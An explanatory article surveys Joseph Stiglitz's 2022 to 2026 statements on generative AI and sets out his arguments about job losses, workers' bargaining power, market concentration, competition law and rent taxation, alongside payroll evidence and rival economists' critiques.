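# Joseph Stiglitz on generative AI, market concentration and regulation, 2023 to 2025

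## Who Joseph Stiglitz is and what he has said about generative AI

Joseph E. Stiglitz, born in 1943, is an American economist at Columbia University and a winner of the 2001 Nobel prize in economics. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has argued that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request) will probably raise inequality if governments leave it to the market. He has made this argument in interviews, talks, op-eds, open letters and one formal paper. He says that AI lowers the demand for labour, may add to the market power of a few firms, and weakens the incentive to produce reliable information. Each claim applies a theory of market failure that he worked out decades earlier.

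### Career and the economics of information

Stiglitz grew up in Gary, Indiana, a steel town. He told The Inequality Podcast, a University of Chicago series, that he had planned to study physics in college but switched to economics in his third year because the gaps he had seen in Gary between rich and poor and between whites and blacks kept bothering him. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a first degree from Amherst College in 1964 and a doctorate from MIT in 1966. His thesis was about how income and wealth come to be distributed among individuals, a subject that he recalls interested very few economists at the time.

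He later chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, under Bill Clinton. He was chief economist of the World Bank from 1997 to 2000, according to Project Syndicate's *Joseph E. Stiglitz*. He is now also chief economist of the Roosevelt Institute, a New York think tank, and so approaches AI as someone who has long campaigned against inequality as well as developed theories about it.

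The Nobel committee honoured Stiglitz for work on asymmetric information, meaning situations in which one side of a deal knows more than the other. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Joseph Stiglitz's Vision of a New Progressive Capitalism* (2024), he showed that such differences can lead markets to inefficient outcomes. Older models of hiring, for example, treated workers as identical or assumed that employers could see at once who was productive. Stiglitz dropped those assumptions. An employer who offers a low wage then learns that whoever accepts it has had no better offer, which is a worrying sign. Badly paid workers also leave when they find something better, and they have less reason to work hard, since losing a bad job costs them little. The employer may therefore do best by paying more than the market rate even while people are looking for work. As a result, wages do not fall far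 enough to employ everyone, and unemployment persists. In such an economy, workers displaced by a new technology such as AI cannot count on falling wages to bring them new jobs.

### Four ways in which markets fail

The case for leaving things to the market rests on the result that, under certain conditions, no reallocation could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. When all buyers and sellers face the same price, each buyer keeps buying until one more unit is worth just what it costs, and each seller keeps producing until one more unit costs just what it earns. The value of the last unit then equals its cost everywhere, which leaves no such improvement to make. This result is the modern form of Adam Smith's invisible hand, and much of Stiglitz's work concerns what happens when its conditions don't hold.

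One condition is that buyers and sellers bear all the costs of what they do. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In an undated interview with Columbia Business School, Stiglitz used pollution as an example. A factory and its customers may both be content with the price while the smoke kills someone with asthma who wasn't part of the deal. The factory produces too much because nobody in the transaction pays for that harm.

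Stiglitz treats knowledge as a public good, something one person can use without leaving less for others. He likes Thomas Jefferson's comparison of knowledge to a candle, which loses nothing when it lights another. Charging for knowledge shuts out people whom it would cost nothing to serve, but a producer who gives it away has no income to pay for finding out more. Markets therefore tend to supply too little knowledge, which is why Stiglitz wants governments to fund basic research.

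Unequal information causes problems even in ordinary bank lending. A bank cannot tell which applicants will repay. If it raises the interest rate, careful borrowers drop out, but those with risky projects stay because they can go bankrupt instead of repaying if their projects fail. Past some point, a higher rate earns the bank less money, so it keeps the rate down and turns people away, including some who would have repaid.

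Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above, or wages below, what competition would allow, as the only petrol station for fifty miles can. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales. It often accompanies market power but does not prove it, since two large rivals may still undercut each other. A firm with market power earns what economists call rent, which is income above the amount needed to get someone to supply the work or capital that earns it. Workers can resist low pay only to the extent that they have bargaining power, meaning that they can get better terms by refusing an offer. Stiglitz told Columbia Business School that Adam Smith had warned of businessmen conspiring to raise prices and depress wages, and had supported unions as a counterweight.

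Showing that a market fails does not show that a government would do better, as one of Stiglitz's own examples illustrates. Private lenders hold back from making student loans because they cannot tell who will repay, although society benefits from educated people. A public guarantee can fix that, but in the United States, he told The Inequality Podcast, the banks won the guarantee and then a law under which bankruptcy does not cancel student debt. His account of politics therefore gives reasons to doubt that the state will do well at correcting the market failures his theory identifies. He does reject the older objection, which he associates with the economist Arthur Okun, that more equality always reduces economic performance. He argues that stronger antitrust law can increase competition, improve performance and reduce inequality at the same time.

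Stiglitz describes inequality as a balance between forces that pull incomes together and forces that push them apart. He says monopoly power, weaker unions, competition from low-paid workers abroad and tax cuts at the top have strengthened the forces pushing incomes apart over the past fifty years. Most of these are matters of policy. He now adds technology and the changing structure of the economy to the list.

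### The Road to Freedom

Stiglitz set out the political side of this theory in *The Road to Freedom: Economics and the Good Society*, published in April 2024. The title is a reply to *The Road to Serfdom* by Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who defended free markets. Stiglitz argues that one person's freedom can limit another's. As Fortune (2024) reported, he borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's line that freedom for the wolves means death for the sheep. In Stiglitz's view, a right to pollute takes away somebody else's right to breathe, or to live, so refusing to regulate favours one side's freedom over the other's. He argues that citizens have to weigh the two freedoms in democratic debate, and government then has to write the result into rules and enforce them.

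This argument applies the idea of externalities to politics. Its weakness, which Stiglitz partly concedes, is that the weighing works only if people trust the rules and those who enforce them. He grants that trust in government has fallen, and he blames much of the fall on interests that want less regulation. The argument also depends on voters being able to find out what is true, which is one reason he treats AI's effect on information as a matter of democracy as well as economics. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he warned that AI threatens to increase inequality if nobody manages it.

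### What he held before ChatGPT

Stiglitz was working on AI well before it was widely discussed. He had written several papers touching on technological progress and inequality with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. In March 2022, Korinek interviewed him about AI for Brookings (2022), the Washington research institution. The fullest short statement of his views from the period is an email exchange with the journalist Julia Angwin, which The Markup published on 25 June 2022 as *How AI Could Undermine an Efficient Market Economy* (2022).

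Stiglitz began with the benefits, saying that AI could make society as a whole richer and free up labour and capital for health care, education, care of the elderly and the move to clean energy. But he said these gains would not necessarily reach everyone, and pointed to the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, when many ordinary people's lives got worse. Less demand for labour, he said, could lower wages and increase inequality and polarisation.

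Stiglitz had three worries about competition. The first was that firms would hoard data, which would make markets less competitive and so encourage more hoarding. The second was that more of the important AI research was happening inside companies that did not share it fully. The third was that firms would use AI to charge each customer a different price, extracting rent from those willing to pay more, so that the firms best at exploiting customers would prosper. Stiglitz held that such pricing undermines the efficiency of the market economy, which depends on everyone facing the same price. In textbook theory, however, a monopolist who could charge every customer exactly what the product is worth to them would sell to everyone willing to cover its cost, so output would not suffer, though the seller would keep all the gains. Real firms guess imperfectly what each customer would pay, so some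 efficiency is lost. His claim that personal pricing shifts money from customers to owners is safer than his claim that it reduces efficiency.

Stiglitz already wanted transparency, accountability for disinformation, and repeal of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He praised Europe's Digital Services Act, which deals with online harms, and its Digital Markets Act, which deals with the power of large platforms. He also called for governments to steer innovation towards technologies that create good jobs. He thought existing policy instead encouraged technology that replaces workers over technology that makes them more productive.

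Stiglitz had therefore made his arguments about labour and market power five months before ChatGPT was released, so he was not merely reacting to the excitement, but he also did not base them on anything particular to generative AI. Only fragments of his argument about information appeared in the interview. He called knowledge a public good and blamed social media firms for training AI to maximise engagement, but he did not yet say that AI might take away the income of those who produce reliable information.

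### The diagnosis of 2025

In slides for a March 2025 talk at Peking University, *AI, The Information Ecosystem, and the Economy*, Stiglitz named as the fundamental problem a misalignment between the incentives of private firms and the interests of society. AI researchers usually use "misalignment" to describe a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In Stiglitz's usage, the system may do exactly what its owner wants, and the harm comes from what the owner finds profitable. A platform that earns money from attention, for example, may gain by making people angry, while society bears the harm from the resulting polarisation. He extends the idea to what he calls the information ecosystem (the people, firms and rules through which information is produced, checked and spread). He argues that a good information ecosystem is a public good, and that private firms will pollute it too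 much and spend too little on cleaning it up.

Stiglitz is much more confident about some of AI's risks than others. He wrote that the net effect on labour will "almost surely" be to replace workers rather than augment them. He was more careful about market power, because nobody yet knew how far AI would become a commodity, with interchangeable models sold at close to cost. On information, he called the answers ambiguous and the stakes enormous. He was also unsure about the benefits. Americans' health has declined despite huge spending on medicine, and since in his view a lack of knowledge did not cause the decline, he asked how AI would help.

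Stiglitz acknowledged long-term risks but confined the talk to short- and medium-term ones and to the wellbeing of society as a whole. His diagnosis therefore doesn't address whether people might lose control of very capable systems. When he asked what society would lose by slowing innovation, he also set aside geopolitical competition, which governments often give as their reason for not slowing down.

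The slides are also a speaker's outline, not a finished argument. They give no model or estimate to support "almost surely," and the claim that Smith's invisible hand "doesn't work" appears as a bullet point, without any qualifications Stiglitz may have added aloud. The deck is good evidence of what he believed in March 2025 and how he ordered his worries, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

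### The main statements, 2023 to 2025

Most of the dates below come from two Columbia Business School pages, *Speeches and Panels by Joseph E. Stiglitz* for the talks and *Joseph E. Stiglitz* for the papers. The op-ed's date comes from Columbia SIPA, the university's school of international affairs.

Two of the interviews are harder to date. Scientific American's *Unregulated AI Will Worsen Inequality, Warns Nobel-Winning Economist Joseph Stiglitz* appeared in print in December 2023 under a different title, but it was online by 3 August, when Euronews reported on it. Capital Brief's *We must avoid dotcom-era policy mistakes when tackling AI, says Joseph Stiglitz* is undated. Stiglitz gave that interview by phone during a speaking tour for the thirtieth anniversary of the Australia Institute, a think tank, which lists the tour as July and August 2024 in *Professor Joseph E. Stiglitz Australian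 Speaking Tour*. Bennett (2024), in *Stiglitz is in the house*, described the tour's first week, with posts from 30 July, so the interview dates from the last days of July or from August.

The Columbia Business School interview is harder to date. It is probably from spring 2025, because Columbia Bizcast released *Joseph Stiglitz on AI, Freedom, and Rethinking Capitalism* (2025), a podcast episode on the same themes, on 24 April 2025. Stiglitz's interview on The Inequality Podcast also appears to be from 2025, because he described a 1973 paper as 52 years old.

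| Date | Title or venue | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | "Technological Change, the Future of Jobs and Development", Oxford Martin School | Talk |
| August 2023; in print December 2023 | Scientific American | Interview |
| 19 March 2024 | *The Guardian*, on tech companies and digital safeguards | Op-ed |
| Late July or August 2024 | Capital Brief | Interview |
| 6 January 2025 | "Information, Communication, and Knowledge", Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Talk |
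| 6 February 2025 | "AI and Economic Risk Assessment and Mitigation", International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Talk |
| 4 March 2025 | "Will Machines Have Free Will?", Columbia University AI Summit | Talk |
| 20 March 2025 | "AI, The Information Ecosystem, and the Economy", Peking University | Slides |
| Probably spring 2025 | Columbia Business School | Interview |
| 2025 | The Inequality Podcast | Interview |
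| 2025 | Open letter on OpenAI | Letter |
| 18 September 2025 | Workshop of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), with Maxim Ventura-Bolet | Talk |
| 6 October 2025 | "The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem", NBER working paper, with Ventura-Bolet | Paper |
| December 2025 | "Information in the Age of AI", *The Digitalist Papers*, with Ventura-Bolet | Essay |

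In March 2026, Stiglitz and Korinek issued a working paper on steering technological progress. Stiglitz set out a "progressive AI agenda" in the *Financial Times* in September and presented it at a summit in India in November (Hindustan Times, *Progressive AI agenda required for a balance between winners, losers*, 2026).

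## Jobs, wages and the bargaining power of workers

Stiglitz's argument about labour begins with routine office work. A program that drafts, checks or summarises text lets fewer people produce the same amount. Whether anyone loses a job then depends on how much demand for the product grows.

Employment in an occupation falls whenever demand for its output grows more slowly than productivity. Suppose 100 copywriters each write 10 texts a week, and AI raises each writer's output to 15. If customers want 1,500 texts instead of 1,000, all 100 writers keep their jobs. If they want only 1,200, employers need 80 writers, even though sales have grown by a fifth. At 1,800 texts, employers would need 120.

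Demand grows partly because AI makes the product cheaper. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, point out that a more efficient way of making something reduces demand for the workers who make it if this elasticity is below one, and creates jobs if it is above one. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether AI will reduce or create jobs, and Stiglitz's forecast rests on his judgement about demand for routine white-collar work.

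### The forecast of 2023

Stiglitz told Scientific American in 2023 that AI would create some jobs but that more would disappear. He thought copywriting and copyediting were vulnerable because much of the work consists of following rules.

Stiglitz expected AI to need people to check its output for errors, bias and made-up references. He came to this conclusion after testing ChatGPT, which somebody had trained on his data, with questions of the kind a journalist might ask. It answered about half of them reasonably and got three completely wrong.

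That test is now a poor guide to what AI can do. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. More reliable models need less checking, which removes some of the human work Stiglitz was counting on and makes his forecast of job losses more plausible.

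Stiglitz also expected AI to weaken workers who already have little bargaining power, especially in the United States. His work with Korinek describes one way this could happen. A worker who is the only person able to do a job can hold out for more pay than one who is easy to replace, so firms have a reason to choose technology that makes workers interchangeable, even if it is less productive. Korinek and Stiglitz give the conveyor belt and the standard procedures of fast-food restaurants as examples. Pay can fall this way without any job losses, so employment figures alone would not show it.

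Stiglitz told Scientific American that he was pessimistic about inequality. He said that with the right policies a country could have higher productivity and less inequality, but he didn't see American politics moving in that direction.

### Poorer countries

By February 2025 his forecast was firmer. In *AI and Economic Risk*, the slides for a talk in Paris, Stiglitz (2025) made the "almost surely" prediction that he repeated in Peking a month later, and included some skilled labour in it. He also predicted that change would "almost surely" cause unemployment if it came too fast, because people need time to change occupations, and that inequality would "almost surely" grow if governments did nothing to counter it.

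Stiglitz thought the effects between countries might be worse than those within them. Many developing countries' main asset is what he calls raw labour, and AI lowers its value. AI may also help firms use raw materials more efficiently, which would reduce the price of some exports, though demand for the materials used in the fastest chips may rise.

Stiglitz had explained the difficulty more fully before ChatGPT's release, in GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*. East Asian countries grew rich by exporting manufactured goods, but manufacturing employment is shrinking worldwide, so African countries may not be able to follow them. A rich country can tax its winners to compensate its losers, but hardly any arrangements exist for doing this across borders.

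He does not estimate the size of these losses. Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a technology that could have the opposite effect. Devices that guide less-skilled workers through complicated factory tasks could make their labour more valuable in poor countries if the devices became cheap there.

### Full employment, retraining and a shorter week

Stiglitz's first remedy is for government to keep total spending in the economy high enough for people who lose one job to find another. His second is to train them for the new work. Both are needed because displaced workers can't fill the new jobs without training, and training won't help them if those jobs don't exist.

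The first remedy could work against his wider aim, depending on how governments pursue it. Stiglitz told GovAI that very low interest rates make capital cheap compared with labour, which encourages firms to look for ways to save labour. A central bank that cut rates to fight AI unemployment might therefore speed up automation. Public investment would fit his argument better, and he has long wanted more of it for infrastructure, education and the move to clean energy. He expected these to need so many workers that he opposed a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) for the next 30 or 40 years.

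He also suggested a shorter legal working week. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set the American standard at 40 hours. Stiglitz told Scientific American that 30 or 35 might now be right, with overtime pay for anyone who works longer. He thought this might need a law because workers are too weak to win it by bargaining. Measured output would be lower than with longer hours, but he regards well-being as the goal.

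If the copywriters worked 32 hours a week, each would produce 12 texts with AI, so meeting demand for 1,200 would take all 100 writers instead of 80. An employer who kept weekly pay unchanged would still get more texts from each writer than before AI. But the cost of a text would fall by only a sixth, instead of a third, so the price would fall less and customers might not buy 1,200. If weekly pay fell along with hours, the lost income would be spread across all the writers.

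### Steering innovation

Stiglitz's most ambitious remedy is to steer innovation towards technologies that create good jobs. *Steering Technological Progress*, a set of conference slides by Korinek and Stiglitz (2022), starts from the premise that progress results from human decisions, at least for now. A navigation app lets someone who doesn't know a city work there as a driver, while a driverless car replaces the driver.

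In their model, people own different amounts of labour and capital, and a firm chooses the technology that yields the most output. If the government could move money between people at no cost, it would choose the same technology and then share out the proceeds. Real transfers are costly, so the government has a reason to steer the choice of technology.

In a hypothetical example, one technology yields 60 for owners and 40 for workers, while another yields 44 and 52. The first produces more in total, 100 against 96. If transfers were costless, the government could take 12 from the owners and give it to the workers, leaving them with 48 and 52. The first technology would then be better for owners and no worse for workers. But if half of every transfer were lost, giving workers 12 would cost owners 24 and leave them with 36. Owners would then be better off with the less productive technology,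 and workers would be no worse off.

For a government that cannot make transfers at all, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), in *Steering Technological Progress*, derive a tax on each technology. With labour as the only factor affected, it is:

τ = −F_ℓA × Cov(u′, ℓ)

Here F_ℓA is the effect of the technology on wages. The covariance is positive if the people who depend most on labour also benefit most from an extra dollar. A technology that lowers their wages is then taxed, and one that raises them is subsidised.

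A robot tax is one application. If a robot can do an hour's work for $15, no worker who does the same job can earn more than that. A tax of $3 an hour raises that limit to $18, and the government can give the revenue to workers. But the tax also leads firms to use fewer robots and produce less, so in the model it is worthwhile only if society gives enough weight to workers' incomes.

In the NBER working paper *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue that steering technological progress brings greater benefits when the safety net is less efficient. As technology lowers the value of labour, those benefits grow at first because workers become poorer and need more help. Past a critical point, the benefits shrink because raising wages for work that is worth almost nothing does little to help anyone. Redistribution then has to take over, and innovation should aim increasingly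 at human well-being instead of labour productivity.

Korinek and Stiglitz's model also complicates the contrast Stiglitz draws in his talks between replacing and augmenting labour, because it implies that augmenting labour is not reliably better for workers. Making each worker more productive is like adding workers, which can push wages down. Korinek and Stiglitz think this happened to drivers when ride-sharing apps cut the time they spent looking for passengers. They consider it likelier that capital and labour depend heavily on each other, in which case improving machines helps wages more than improving workers' tools.

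### Can governments tell which innovations to favour?

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, argues that officials cannot judge an innovation in advance, because they would have to predict how workers will use it, how far it will raise productivity, whether other firms will hire as a result, and which later inventions it will make possible. Mechanical telephone switches put many American women out of work from the 1930s, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less. But later groups of young women found other work, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. EIG would help displaced workers and leave the technology alone. It also fears that large AI companies, which know more than their regulators, would end up writing the rules.

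Korinek and Stiglitz concede that their proposals are harder to apply to more fundamental innovations, but they argue that people do have a sense of who will gain and lose from many innovations. Where officials don't know, the inventors might, and government could commit in advance to act once an innovation's effects are clear.

The last suggestion is the strongest, because it replaces a forecast with a measurement. It still depends on firms believing that the government will act years later, when a successful company will have more money to spend on lobbying. Relying on inventors is riskier, because a company that expected a subsidy for helping workers would say that its product helps them. Some of the measures need little foresight. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's plain-language account, recommends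 lower taxes on labour and a say for workers in how their firms use technology.

Economists also disagree about whether there is a market failure to correct. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) draws on economist Joshua Gans's critique of a similar proposal by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson. Gans asks which market failure steering would fix. Korinek and Stiglitz's answer is that redistribution is costly and that firms gain by making workers replaceable. But Costinot and Werning find in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2019) that technological progress is always welcome, even when governments have only limited taxes. In their model, the government can tax incomes at varying rates, whereas in Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest model it cannot redistribute at all. The value of steering therefore depends on how well a country can tax and spend.

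### A painful transition, then an assistant

Stiglitz sounded more hopeful about the long run in a March 2026 Fortune interview, *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI 'reallocation' era arrives* (Gioino, 2026). He said the transition would still be painful because the United States has no system for managing large-scale displacement, and that the bursting of what he considers an AI investment bubble could make it worse. He compared the transition to the Great Depression, when more productive farms needed fewer workers, but those workers had no way to leave the countryside until the government mobilised for the Second World War.

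After that, Stiglitz expected AI to help people do their jobs. It could improve a teacher's lesson plans without replacing the teacher. A plumber could enter the symptoms of a fault and get a diagnosis, but a person would still have to repair the pipe. He calls this "IA," for intelligence assisting.

This changes his time horizon more than his view. The Paris slides covered only the short and medium term, and in 2023 he already expected people to use AI as a tool. He still told Gioino that AI would have a particularly large effect on routine white-collar jobs. Teaching and plumbing were never in that group, so their survival doesn't contradict his forecast. Their survival also creates no openings for displaced office workers, who would need the retraining and new industries that he says are missing.

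### The evidence so far

The best-known payroll evidence supports part of the forecast. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the rest it grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

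The decline in young people's employment is concentrated where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, as Stiglitz's argument predicts. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. But experienced workers show no comparable gap, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and base pay has not adjusted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement, so Stiglitz's prediction that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates has not come true so far.

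They do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Using unemployment insurance records, Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then followed interest rates. After they accounted for those rates, exposure to AI after the release explained almost nothing more.

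Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that the effect of rates alone would not naturally be concentrated among young workers in occupations where AI automates tasks. Both results may be right, because unemployment claims capture people who have lost jobs but miss many graduates who never got one. Frank and colleagues examined graduates separately and found that those from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates, with gaps opening before ChatGPT. Higher interest rates may have started the decline, and AI may have prolonged it.

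Broader studies mostly find little overall job loss from AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews work that found average gains in employment and total pay in more exposed sectors, with declines where AI substitutes directly for workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports no fall in industry payrolls linked to AI exposure through the first quarter of 2026. It adds that payrolls would look the same at this stage if AI's effect were slow, because hiring within occupations should change first.

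National figures do not suggest mass displacement. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026. But employers cut 6,000 jobs, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, so the low rate partly reflects people who stopped looking for work. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire. However, hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and a shortage of workers would normally push wages up faster than that.

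Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers, is a harder test for Stiglitz's theory. It falls when pay grows more slowly than output. Korinek notes in his account for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that US output per person has about doubled since 1980, while the median wage has grown by barely 10% after inflation. Part of that gap reflects faster pay growth among high earners, which does not change labour's share, and most of the gap opened before generative AI existed. The gap supports Stiglitz's concern about inequality but does not show that AI caused it.

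Layoff counts are smaller than headlines about AI suggest. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI and 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The layoffs go back to May 2023, and only about 1,200 came in October 2026, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But the count leaves out people whom employers never hired, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found AI's effect in hiring.

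Goldman's economists project that AI could displace one worker in 11, with most layoffs likely to wait for a recession, because companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Workers who lose AI-exposed jobs already take about five weeks longer to find new ones, and those aged 35 and over fare worst (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). If Goldman is right about the timing, low unemployment during an investment boom is little evidence for or against Stiglitz's forecast, which can be better tested when the boom ends.

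## Market power, antitrust and taxation

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, competition affects how much those owners keep. Customers get most of the gain through low prices when many firms sell similar models, but shareholders keep it when a few firms can hold prices up. In his Paris slides of February 2025, Stiglitz said market power might worsen AI's effect on inequality, depending on how far AI became a commodity, which he still considered uncertain, and on how well governments enforced competition law.

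### From market power to politics and back

Stiglitz described a vicious circle that begins with the rent earned by firms with market power. Most of this rent goes to people already well off, because the bottom half of Americans own only about 1% of stock market wealth (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*). Wealthy people can use the rent to gain political influence. Politicians then tolerate market power and keep taxes low, and the rents grow again.

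Stiglitz told Gioino that the technology leaders promoting AI were also pushing for smaller government, which would leave the state less able to help displaced workers. He put it more strongly in a December 2026 interview for the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, saying that big technology firms buy politics and that America now has oligarchs (肥田, 2026, *スティグリッツ教授が説く2027年の課題｢テック独占は格差を広げる､AI暴走への規制が急務だ｣*). He also said that AI could run out of control, that the firms' market power has obstructed its regulation, and that self-regulation would fail as it did in banking.

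Stiglitz doesn't estimate how strongly rents and influence reinforce each other. If an extra $1 of rent buys enough influence to bring in another 50 cents, which then brings in 25 cents, and so on, the total approaches $2. The total grows without limit only if each dollar brings in at least another dollar. In that case governments need to act urgently, before the firms become too strong to regulate. Otherwise they can wait for better evidence.

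### Why AI might concentrate

Stiglitz told Capital Brief in 2024 that it was hard to reach firm conclusions about competition in AI. He described one school of thought that parts of the industry tend towards a "very strong natural monopoly", a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. In the 1990s, when he worked in the Clinton administration, he had worried about competition on the internet. He blames the competition policy of that time for the later dominance of a few technology companies.

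Stiglitz commented on *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a paper by his co-author Anton Korinek and the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra. Korinek and Vipra explain that a developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model and then very little for each answer. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. In November 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for about 100,000 syllables of text. Spending on computing power for the leading models had been roughly tripling every year.

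Suppose customers pay $6 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each firm must spend $1 billion a year on training to keep up. The market can then support six firms, or two if training costs triple. If the $6 billion triples as well, all six can stay. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

Control of inputs may matter more than the cost structure. One bank estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which developers need for training. Large technology companies also own data that their rivals cannot get, and researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips. Korinek and Vipra add a feedback loop particular to AI, in which a lab with a better model can use it to write the code for the next one and so pull further ahead. This concern grows as AI does more of the work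 of building AI.

Stucke and Ezrachi (2025), in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, look at the whole chain, from chips, cloud computing and data to models and applications. They argue that in a competitive market, each layer would have several rivals and no firm would operate in more than one layer. That standard is probably too strict, because when separate companies supply the chips, the cloud and the model, each may add its own markup, and a single integrated firm may charge customers less. But a company that sells cloud computing and also develops models could withhold computing power from rival labs, and Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft had this kind of leverage over OpenAI.

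There were also good reasons to doubt that one lab would take the whole market. Unlike a social network user, a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023, but just over a year later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two highest-ranked models could be expected to prefer the leader's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and Meta let most companies download its Llama models for free.

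### Competition law

Stiglitz's first remedy is stronger competition law, properly enforced. He thinks the EU's Digital Markets Act moves in the right direction but "probably doesn't go far enough". He also asked whether Europe could fight global monopolies on its own.

The case for setting rules in advance, as the Act does, is that ordinary antitrust cases take years. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that keeping a market open to newcomers is much easier than reopening it, and point out that the big platforms have stayed dominant through years of lawsuits and fines. For AI, Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators could require common technical standards, so that business customers can switch models easily, and could stop dominant firms from favouring their own products. Regulators could also look harder at deals that have the effect of a merger without being one. In March 2024, Microsoft hired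 the founders and most of the staff of a smaller lab, Inflection AI, in return for a $650 million licensing deal.

Some of these measures conflict with other aims. Making firms share data helps newcomers but can weaken privacy, and making firms publish how their models work may help people misuse those models. Stiglitz wants both more competition and more safety regulation, so he would have to say which takes priority when they conflict.

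In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into whether the Act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The investigations matter more for AI than the fines do, because most labs have to buy cloud services.

American courts have been more cautious. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because generative AI had brought Google new competition. Two months later another judge rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta. The uncertainty Stiglitz acknowledged about commodification therefore matters in antitrust cases, because a judge who expects AI to increase competition has less reason to break up a company.

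### Trade deals and digital taxes

A trade agreement can prevent a country from using even strong laws it has passed. In *Joe Biden has just dealt a big defeat to big tech*, Stiglitz (2024) accused industry lobbyists of using trade talks for this purpose. The first Trump administration had proposed rules at the World Trade Organization that would have stopped governments from restricting the movement of data across borders. Related proposals would have given digital platforms new secrecy rights, which he argued would have prevented officials from screening AI systems before release. The Biden administration withdrew its support for the rules.

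The data proposal allowed exceptions for legitimate public policy, but Stiglitz replied that the wording came from a WTO exception that had failed in 46 of the 48 cases where governments tried to use it. This is his best evidence, because it shows how little protection the exception might give in practice. His claim that the rules would have barred Biden's own order restricting transfers of sensitive data to China is weaker, because trade agreements usually have a separate national security exception, which the United States could have used.

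The lobbyists lost, which is also evidence against the strongest version of Stiglitz's vicious circle argument. He would answer that they lost only because officials noticed proposals that few people knew existed.

Stiglitz also wants governments to be free to tax digital companies, and in Paris he listed international prohibitions on such taxes among the causes of low taxation. A digital services tax is usually a small percentage of the revenue a company earns from users in a country. It is hard to avoid because moving customers to a tax haven is harder than moving profits there. Trade pressure can make such a tax hard to keep, as it did in Canada, which dropped its tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

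Such a tax is also a crude way to capture rents. With a 3% tax, a company with revenue of $100 and costs of $60 pays $3 and still makes a profit of $37. A company with the same revenue and costs of $98 also pays $3, which turns its $2 profit into a $1 loss. If the second company is a new AI firm trying to compete with the first, the tax protects the firm with market power.

### Taxing rents

A tax on rent, meaning profit above the normal return, avoids this problem. Suppose a monopolist could earn $80, $100 or $90 of rent a year at three different prices. It chooses the price that earns $100. With a 30% tax it would keep $56, $70 or $63, so the same price is still best. The government collects $30, and customers pay no more than before.

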